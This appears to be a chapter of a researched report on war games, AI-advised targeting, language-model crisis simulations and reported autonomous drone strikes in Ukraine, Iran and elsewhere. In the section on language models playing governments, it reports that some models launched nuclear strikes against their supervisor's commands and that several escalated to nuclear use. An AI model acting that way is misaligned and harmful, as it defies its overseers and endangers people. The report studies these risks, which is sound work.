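War games and simulations let researchers repeat an invented crisis and change one thing at a time. Historians cannot do this with real events, for example by rerunning the 1983 alarm with a more trusting officer on duty. In a war game, people play commanders or leaders and decide how to respond to a scenario. In some newer simulations, AI language models make those decisions instead.

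### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same crisis seven times and changed only the type of aircraft. The 28 players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He assigned them at random to teams of three to five, which played American planning cells at a regional air headquarters. In the scenario, an invented state called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

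All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 per cent, that the three teams proposing strikes were the three that lost a crew. That is fairly good evidence for such a small study, but it is fragile, because if one of the drone teams had also proposed strikes, the corresponding chance would have been 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent.

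Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" A colonel whose team lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But both kinds of team mostly discussed practical worries about further attacks, looking weak and starting a war. One drone team threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets. The jets would have put crews back within range of Katunia's missiles, so the next shootdown might have been much more dangerous.

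The teams that lost a crew also showed some restraint. On one team, an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites or the enemy's command posts, while an Air Force officer wanted to position forces first and wait. The team settled on striking a single missile site. In the toy model of escalation described earlier, the Army officer's plan would have been a reply stronger than the attack. The team's discussion led to a weaker reply, and two automated forces trading fire would have no such discussion.

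Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, giving them a similar scenario and five possible responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even if rescuers had saved the pilot, so deaths don't explain the whole difference. Two real incidents follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

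The game measured only the first response to an attack, not the exchange that might follow, because nobody played Katunia. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, but in a real crisis politicians would probably make the final decision. Lin-Greenberg also warns that low stakes and short timelines may make players take more risks than they would in reality. This should affect both kinds of team, so it matters less for comparing them than for predicting how often a real government would strike. The game also did not test how people respond when software chooses the target, because the Predator is remotely piloted.

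A mild response to losing a drone could encourage people to shoot at drones. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another game, in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. This is close to Leys's prediction that crises would become more likely but less dangerous. The games support the direction of both effects, but they can't show which is larger.

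### Machine speed in a human game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND war game with a more worrying result. Human players could put their systems on different autonomous settings, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, as critics of autonomous weapons predict.

However, this was a single exploratory game. It shows that machine speed could cause escalation, but not how often it would do so or whether crewed forces would have avoided it. To find out, researchers would have to run the same scenario several times with and without the autonomous systems.

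A more general problem with games between opposing forces is that somebody has to decide what happens when the forces meet, either by writing rules beforehand or by judging each encounter. If the rules make an autonomous ship fire within a second of detecting a threat, the game will probably produce fast escalation, but mainly because of that rule. Lin-Greenberg left out the opposing team partly to avoid this kind of bias, but that also removed the interaction that the RAND researchers wanted to study.

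Players in the RAND game used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as the army in Schelling's example burns its bridge. This would be harder in a real confrontation, because a rival usually cannot see a ship's software settings as it could see a burning bridge, and it may not believe an announcement about them. If one side increases its ships' autonomy and the other doesn't notice, the danger rises without any added deterrence.

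The RAND game also suggested that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since a rival has less to fear from attacking a drone if the owner is likely to respond mildly. But RAND found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not make a country seem less committed to defending an ally. That is some evidence, though from only one game, against Leys's scenario in which South Korea loses faith in the United States after robots replace American troops.

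CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a series of crisis simulations run in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The designers varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI and found no observable effect on players' strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, including diplomacy and economic pressure, whatever the rival's AI could do. This contradicts the RAND result less than it seems to, because CSIS tested whether people plan differently against a rival with more AI, whereas in the RAND game the machines' speed changed events after players had made their plans.

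War games can also miss a real effect if there are too few of them. Suppose teams have a 75 per cent chance of proposing strikes after losing a crew and a 25 per cent chance after losing a drone. Even with this large difference, seven games like Lin-Greenberg's would show a perfect split only about 13 per cent of the time, with every team that lost a crew proposing strikes and no team that lost a drone doing so. Any weaker result could easily be chance.

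Games about uncrewed systems often test whether the systems help to win a war, rather than whether they lead to escalation. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored the use of long-range submarine drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones looked promising for surveillance before the conflict, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks at narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The report concluded that they would be useful but not decisive. This is indirectly relevant to escalation, because such drones would give a country less reason to start a war than a decisive weapon would.

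### Who follows a machine's advice?

A person who approves a machine's targets can prevent the machine's mistakes only by rejecting its bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst.

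People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, while those who know more also know its limits.

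The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts sensible changes made after correct advice together with changes made after wrong advice. It mainly shows who relied on the AI, whether or not this led to mistakes.

A later experiment did separate them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey participants.

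Those percentages understate how often people accepted the AI's false identifications, because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets accepted 8.3 per cent of false identifications and members of the public accepted 18.2 per cent.

This is encouraging for the armed forces, but training may not fully explain the difference. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds. The public was right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. The public also took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

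Military education didn't seem to reduce the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. Cadets did this in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and both groups did it much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar error when they misjudged an airliner that Aegis had tracked correctly. Training that only teaches officers to distrust a machine could therefore make some accidents more likely.

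People may also be worse at catching errors in a real command post than they were in the experiment. Participants had to identify the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the system's classification from the start, which makes it harder to form an independent opinion. The participants also didn't believe that a missile was about to hit them.

### Language models playing governments

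Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate replies to written instructions. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five of them as national leaders: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. Each simulation began with a cyberattack, an invasion or no crisis. One model then played all eight invented nations for 14 days, choosing each nation's daily actions from a list of 27 that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack.

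All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to the researchers' policy brief for Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. But violent actions were rare, and peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out.

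The same model played all eight nations, so any tendency in the model appeared in every government. The simulation therefore resembles a world in which all governments take advice from the same model. Its results apply less well to a crisis between governments that use different models or none.

People also escalate in war games, so a model's behaviour means little without a human comparison. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, a study of escalation that draws on the war in Ukraine, most participants felt drawn to escalate in every scenario, even though they expected little advantage from it.

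In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared the responses of 107 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of players simulated by language models. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and they did not reproduce meaningful differences between opponents.

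These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including some that reason at length before answering. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reports that these models still took catastrophic actions in simulations, that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

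### What a prompt or a scoring scale can change

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that some of this alarm is premature because users can reduce escalation with little effort. They repeated the version of Rivera's simulation that starts without a crisis, using one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which they chose as a hard test because it had little safety training. They then changed either the wording of the prompt or the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word.

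| Change to the simulation | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | None |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to plan while reducing the risk of unintended responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about avoiding escalation had much more effect than telling it about escalation. With the de-escalation instruction, the model used no nuclear weapons in any of its ten runs. It still escalated over the 14 days, but its average escalation score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

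A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often. If word *i* has probability *pᵢ* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of writing "negotiate" and a 20 per cent chance of writing "attack". At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "attack" falls to about 6 per cent, and at 0.01 it almost vanishes. This works because "negotiate" was already the more likely word. If the percentages were the other way round, lowering the temperature would make the model attack almost every time. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but whether it also makes the model safer depends on what the model already tends to do.

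The scoring scale affects the results too. A de-escalatory action such as opening peace talks scores −2, while a nuclear attack scores 60. A nation that opened talks every day for 14 days and then launched one nuclear attack would score 32 in total. Weighting nuclear attacks heavily is reasonable, but it means the average can depend on a few rare actions. A researcher could also accurately describe nuclear use as very rare or alarmingly common, depending on whether they counted it per action or per game. In the unmodified simulation, each nation took about 32 actions, of which an average of 0.08 were nuclear. That is one action in 400, but with eight nations it comes to about six nuclear actions in every ten games.

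The score also ignores whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A government that gave in to every demand would score well. If an instruction of fewer than 50 words can more than halve the score, different wording could plausibly raise it, whether an official wants a tougher answer or someone writes the prompt carelessly.

Elbaum and Panter also describe a larger study by Jensen and colleagues, which tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A ministry that tested one model in one role could easily misjudge how another model, or the same model in another role, would behave.

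### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

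| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports tactical nuclear use (battlefield weapons, not attacks on an enemy's homeland) in 95 per cent of the games. This is higher than any figure in the table because it counts every game in which either side used such weapons.

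After a model made a nuclear threat or went further, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained, lost every game against the other models, and used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against the other models. In one of these games, it showed restraint for most of the crisis and then launched a large nuclear attack on the final turn. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this behaviour. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate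 their effect from that of other features of those scenarios.

Payne suggests that models might avoid concessions because of their training, or because they reason that any concession would be disastrous for their reputation. The prompts may also have contributed. One scenario's prompt included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this when it explained why it had to act. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini repeatedly described unpredictability as a strategic asset. A model that follows its instructions well may look aggressive because it was playing an aggressive character. That can't explain all the differences between models that faced the same scenarios, but it makes their "personalities" harder to interpret.

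The simulation also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of games. Games averaged about 31 choices, which suggests that at least 6 per cent of choices led to accidents. Such a high rate is useful for studying accidents but is little evidence of how often they happen in real armed forces.

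Of the three all-out nuclear wars in the table, Gemini chose one and the accident rule caused the other two. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those two games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's paper sometimes treats these outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choice. It also points out that both games ended immediately, so the model had no chance to explain the accident.

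This criticism is fair, but the two cases still illustrate how an accident's consequences depend on how far the two sides have already escalated on purpose. A small error that might only make a diplomatic protest harsher can lead to nuclear war if it happens after a final nuclear warning.

Payne's numerical scale can also mislead. The models saw only descriptions of the options, which he scored for his analysis. Returning to the starting position scores 0, major conventional operations 80, a final nuclear warning 950 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its rivals' moves were off by an average of 85 points. An error of that size could mean failing to predict a conventional offensive near the bottom of the scale, or expecting a final warning when the rival chose all-out nuclear war near the top.

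War on the Rocks praised the study's design but warned against concluding that AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation. The study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better with the same instructions. But it is good evidence that a model that behaves cautiously in one situation may not do so in another.

Some newer games combine people and models. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. The prompt instructed the model to weigh its aims against the risk of escalation and the pressures on Russian institutions. Such a model could be a useful practice opponent, but any restraint it shows may come from the prompt, and a real Russian government may not think that way. Researchers therefore need to calibrate AI players and run games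 often enough to test the results statistically, as War on the Rocks argues.

### From simulated leaders to real headquarters

The behaviour of a language model playing a president is weak evidence of how a drone's targeting software will behave. The language model takes a description of a crisis and chooses among written options, based on patterns in what people have written about war and politics. Targeting software typically takes an image or a radar signal and estimates the probability that it shows, say, a tank, without accounting for the enemy's resolve or the reputation of the drone's owner. If the probability is high enough and the rules allow it, the drone attacks.

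Text-only language models and programs that only recognise tanks also fail in different ways. GPT-5.2 became more violent when a prompt contained a deadline, while sun glint might make a tank-recognition program fire at the wrong target. Neither trigger would affect the other system. To learn whether two swarms would escalate, researchers would need to test their sensors, attack thresholds and rules for returning fire against each other, which none of the language-model studies did.

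Their results are much more relevant to decision support. According to Elbaum and Panter, the US government already uses language models to plan for possible scenarios and suggest courses of action. In their example, an officer at the American military headquarters for Europe could enter data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. A model that never suggests concessions, as in Payne's games, could make the officer's options more dangerous, even though the officer makes the final recommendation.

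Findings about language models do not automatically apply to other military decision-support systems, which do different work. Kahn and colleagues describe the American Maven Smart System, which uses image recognition and combined data to identify targets. With it, twenty people in an American airborne corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces also used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses Delta and similar software to combine battlefield data.

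The difference may shrink. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reports that arms companies already sell software that assigns tasks to drones, and have partnered with AI companies to develop military uses for their most advanced models. If a language model wrote a swarm's orders, a badly worded prompt could affect which targets the swarm attacked.

Few experiments have tested how people use a machine's advice during a crisis. The aircraft experiments studied how people use such advice, but not in a crisis, while Payne studied machines whose crisis decisions nobody reviewed. In a real headquarters, an officer under pressure would decide whether to pass on a model's recommendation. The officer might reject a reckless suggestion, or might accept it because the model explains it fluently.

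### Do uncrewed systems calm a crisis or sharpen it?

The human games seem to disagree about whether uncrewed systems make escalation more likely, but they tested different parts of a crisis.

| Study | What it tested | Who controlled the response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | Losing a drone or a crewed aircraft | People with 30 minutes to discuss it | Milder responses to losing a drone |
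| RAND | A conflict involving autonomous systems | Players and the systems they had set to act autonomously | Machine speed led to inadvertent escalation |
| CSIS | Facing a rival with more or less AI | People | No observable effect on strategy |

These differences in design could explain the disagreement. Lin-Greenberg's players had time to notice that nobody had died and to decide that the drone was not worth a war. When a machine returns fire within a second, nobody has that time. The results are therefore compatible if uncrewed systems make escalation less likely when people control the response, but more likely when machines do. But the games also differed in their scenarios, their weapons and whether an opponent could reply, so any of these might be the real reason. Researchers could find out by running one scenario in four versions, with crewed or uncrewed forces and with human or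 automatic responses, but none of these studies did so.

The two effects could also occur in the same crisis. Two groups of drone boats might exchange fire before anyone could intervene, and both governments might then decide that a few lost machines did not justify a war. That decision would probably depend on whether the exchange had killed anyone.

Suppose, as an invented example, that crewed patrols exchange fire in 1 of every 400 encounters, and that leaders escalate 60 per cent of the time because people have died. The risk of escalation is 0.15 per cent per encounter. Uncrewed patrols exchange fire four times as often, but leaders escalate only 10 per cent of the time when only machines are lost, so the risk falls to 0.1 per cent. If half of the uncrewed exchanges also kill someone, perhaps on a nearby ship, and leaders escalate after 60 per cent of those, the risk rises to 0.35 per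 cent, more than twice that of the crewed patrols.

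## What has happened in combat so far?

Combat tests weapons more harshly than a war game does, because they face real jamming, bad weather and an enemy trying to defeat them. But nobody controls the conditions, and armies choose what to disclose. By late 2026, two attacks in Ukraine stood out in the public record because drones with no link to an operator had reportedly chosen their own final targets and killed people. The first was near Bakhmut in 2024, and the evidence for it comes mostly from one man. The second, in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, left wreckage.

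### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". People chose the area and launch time, and software selected the targets. The drones sent back no video, so nobody could watch or intervene.

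Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", a modest result for ten drones. Several may have hit the same target, crashed or found nothing, and we can't tell which from Kokhanovskyy's boast that "everything will be dead". The later flights could show that soldiers had died, but not how the software had classified them. If a drone had attacked a civilian or a man trying to surrender, there would be no recording of it.

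Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. It calls the drones a small swarm, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they exchanged messages or only flew out together. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because officially it has no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy sells drone technology, which gives him a reason to exaggerate, but he made the claim at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, even though Ukraine's rules forbid what he described.

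The test was apparently a one-off. One academic inferred that it must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. That may be right, but the rules could also explain why nobody repeated it. Doubts about performance do have some independent support. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He and the other Ukrainian drone makers interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said an operator always orders the final strike.

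These may not have been the first such deaths. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) describes a United Nations report on the war in Libya, where one side used Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. It is unclear from the UN report whether the drones killed anyone.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing Russian drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise a New York Times investigation of the incident. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the newspaper that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. On the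 final approach it was supposed to pick its own target, apparently a propane tank, which the drone's makers had trained it to recognise.

The drone did not reach a tank. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and that its debris killed the three people.

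Investigators had to work out from wreckage who or what had been steering. Their findings fit some explanations better than others.

| Finding | A pilot steered by radio | The drone flew to fixed coordinates | The drone chose its final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| A camera, a minicomputer and stored pictures of the terrain | Fits | Fits, since the pictures help with navigation | Fits |
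| Code for recognising and attacking certain kinds of object | Not needed | Not needed | Fits |

A missing antenna is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than some headlines implied. A cruise missile that follows a map also needs no pilot, and a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has a pilot but no radio, although investigators would probably have noticed the cable's spool. The code is the most important evidence, and outsiders know about it from the Ukrainian experts who examined it.

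The evidence for the hardware is stronger. Reporters photographed the minicomputers inside two other drones from the attacks on the city, and the American chip company Nvidia confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. But as Meduza points out, the Times published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, but this would be an odd story to invent while it is testing similar systems itself. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are trying out drones in Crimea that select targets on their own.

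Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in the commentary *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but they also selected one particular petrol station. Under the American definition, the tanks at that station might count as a specific group that a person chose, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The scattered tank formation that Just Security imagined raises the same difficulty.

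The fatal mistake also seems to have been in flying, not in recognising a target. A pilot with a video link might have flown clear of the building, or seen people and turned away. But a pilot ordered to hit a petrol station could easily have killed as many people by hitting it. The case is better evidence that a weapon nobody can correct is dangerous than that software mistakes people for propane tanks.

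It was hardly a technological surprise, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says Russia had been testing these drones over the city since May. Nvidia said it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track them through resellers. Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile with a manufacturing date of March 2025, long after the main export restrictions began.

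Such weapons are still unusual. According to Meduza, both armies use machine vision on a large scale only to hold a target that an operator has already chosen. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (November 2026) likewise described autonomous weapons as not yet widely used. It added that analysts had noted their use by Russia and in American attacks on Iran, but gave no details of the Iranian case.

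### Target lists in the Iran war

In the Iran war, AI is known to have supported human decisions about strikes. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, in the attack that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. People using Maven still order each strike, and an ordinary weapon carries it out.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a system that collects data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals. In 2024, 179 sources fed data to the American headquarters for the Middle East. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The officer then picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.

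Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The pace of the campaign was very high, especially at the start. CSIS gives the figure for the first day, *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) gives the figure for the first 11 days, and Klare gives a White House count for the first 38 days.

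| Period | Reported strikes or targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 11 days | 5,500 | 500 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The often-repeated figure of 1,000 targets a day therefore describes only the opening of the campaign. It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). These comparisons have different baselines, and neither separates the effect of the software from that of the number of aircraft and missiles available. Planners could also have listed many of Iran's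 fixed bases years in advance.

Cooper said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. DefenseScoop noted that he didn't name the AI systems his command had used. There are no public figures for how many targets Maven proposed, how often officers rejected one, or how long they took to decide.

Knowing the pace isn't enough to answer that last question. In an invented example, 50 officers working 12 hours each could spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Five officers working the same hours would have less than four minutes per target, though both teams would have a person in the loop.

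### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, but satellite pictures show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016.

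The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on how the error persisted. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said senior officers also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

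Accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that people had made the error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had used the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended striking on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, reports that people involved in the internal review said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

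These accounts can both be true if people failed to correct a database, software turned the false entry into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. That would be automation bias, not a failure of image recognition. Livingstone cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Better scores on that test would not have saved the school, because the building was at the location listed in the database.

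Defense One (2026) argued that the strike showed targeting moving faster than people could check each step. Speed probably mattered on the day, but several unhurried reviews in previous years had missed the same mistake, so slowing the process down might not have been enough by itself.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. According to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck, but had released no formal findings more than 120 days later. They were still unpublished on 23 October. Until they appear, accounts of AI's role in the strike rest largely on anonymous sources.

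Once launched, the missiles chose nothing. A treaty that banned every autonomous weapon would have left the whole chain of decisions in place.

### Did any of these attacks widen a war?

There is no sign that the attacks near Bakhmut or in Zaporizhzhia escalated the war. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for years, and a handful of deaths, however they came about, gave neither government a new reason to fight. Even Operation Spiderweb, which damaged Russian nuclear bombers, did not bring a nuclear response. The Minab strike came in the opening hours of a war that the United States and Israel had started deliberately. It may have hardened Iranian attitudes, but there is no public evidence that a machine's choice of target led to a later expansion of the war.

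The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to what theorists worry about, since both countries have nuclear weapons and both used drones in large numbers. Human decisions started it. Gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked sites in Pakistan with missiles.

Drones came next. India said it had struck Pakistani air-defence radars on 8 May in response to drones and missiles that Pakistan had sent the night before. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Harops, Israeli loitering weapons that were developed from the Harpy but usually have an operator. India then accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in one night, probably to test India's defences, and Pakistan denied it. On 10 May the two sides attacked each other's air bases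 with missiles, and a ceasefire followed within hours.

Uncrewed systems were clearly part of this escalation, but it seems to have been deliberate, with governments ordering each main step and announcing most of them. It is harder to judge whether the drones made things better or worse. They let each side hit back without risking a pilot, which may have delayed the missile attacks on air bases. They also led to two days of incidents that each government could cite as a reason for its next move. Both effects would be expected from Lin-Greenberg's war games.

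An unintended strike could easily have gone unnoticed. If one drone out of several hundred had homed in on the wrong radar, the side under attack could not have told it from the rest, and the side that launched it would have had no reason to admit the mistake.

### Ambiguous drones over NATO countries

Drones that crossed into NATO countries from September 2025 are a better test of how governments respond to an act they can't interpret, because those countries were not at war. Most of the drones whose type is known followed preset routes. They were not autonomous weapons under the US definition, but they raised the same question of whether anyone had sent them there deliberately.

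On the night of 9 September, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down some of them. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump suggested it could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected that.

How strongly the number of drones supports Tusk depends on whether any errors were independent. In the earlier example of a government blaming malfunctions, the victim was 96 per cent sure of an attack after three separate incidents. If an accident would have required 20 drones to stray for 20 separate reasons, it is almost impossible. But if one jammer misled them all, they count as a single incident, and their number is little evidence of an attack. Ukraine reported more than 400 drones in that night's attack,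 so perhaps one in 20 ended up in Poland. To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need the routes stored in the wreckage and a record of where the jamming was.

Poland asked for consultations with its allies before it was certain whether the drones had come by accident or design. The allies sent more aircraft and air defences to the region within days, but did not attack the launch sites. This response made sense in either case, which is probably the best quality a response to an ambiguous act can have.

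Other governments were also cautious. When a drone crossed into Romania on 13 September, two fighters followed it, but their pilots held fire because of the danger to people below, and it flew back towards Ukraine. On 22 September unidentified drones closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours. The Danes had no wreckage to examine, so they could not confidently blame anyone. Denmark's prime minister called the incident the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure so far and would not rule out Russia, which denied involvement.

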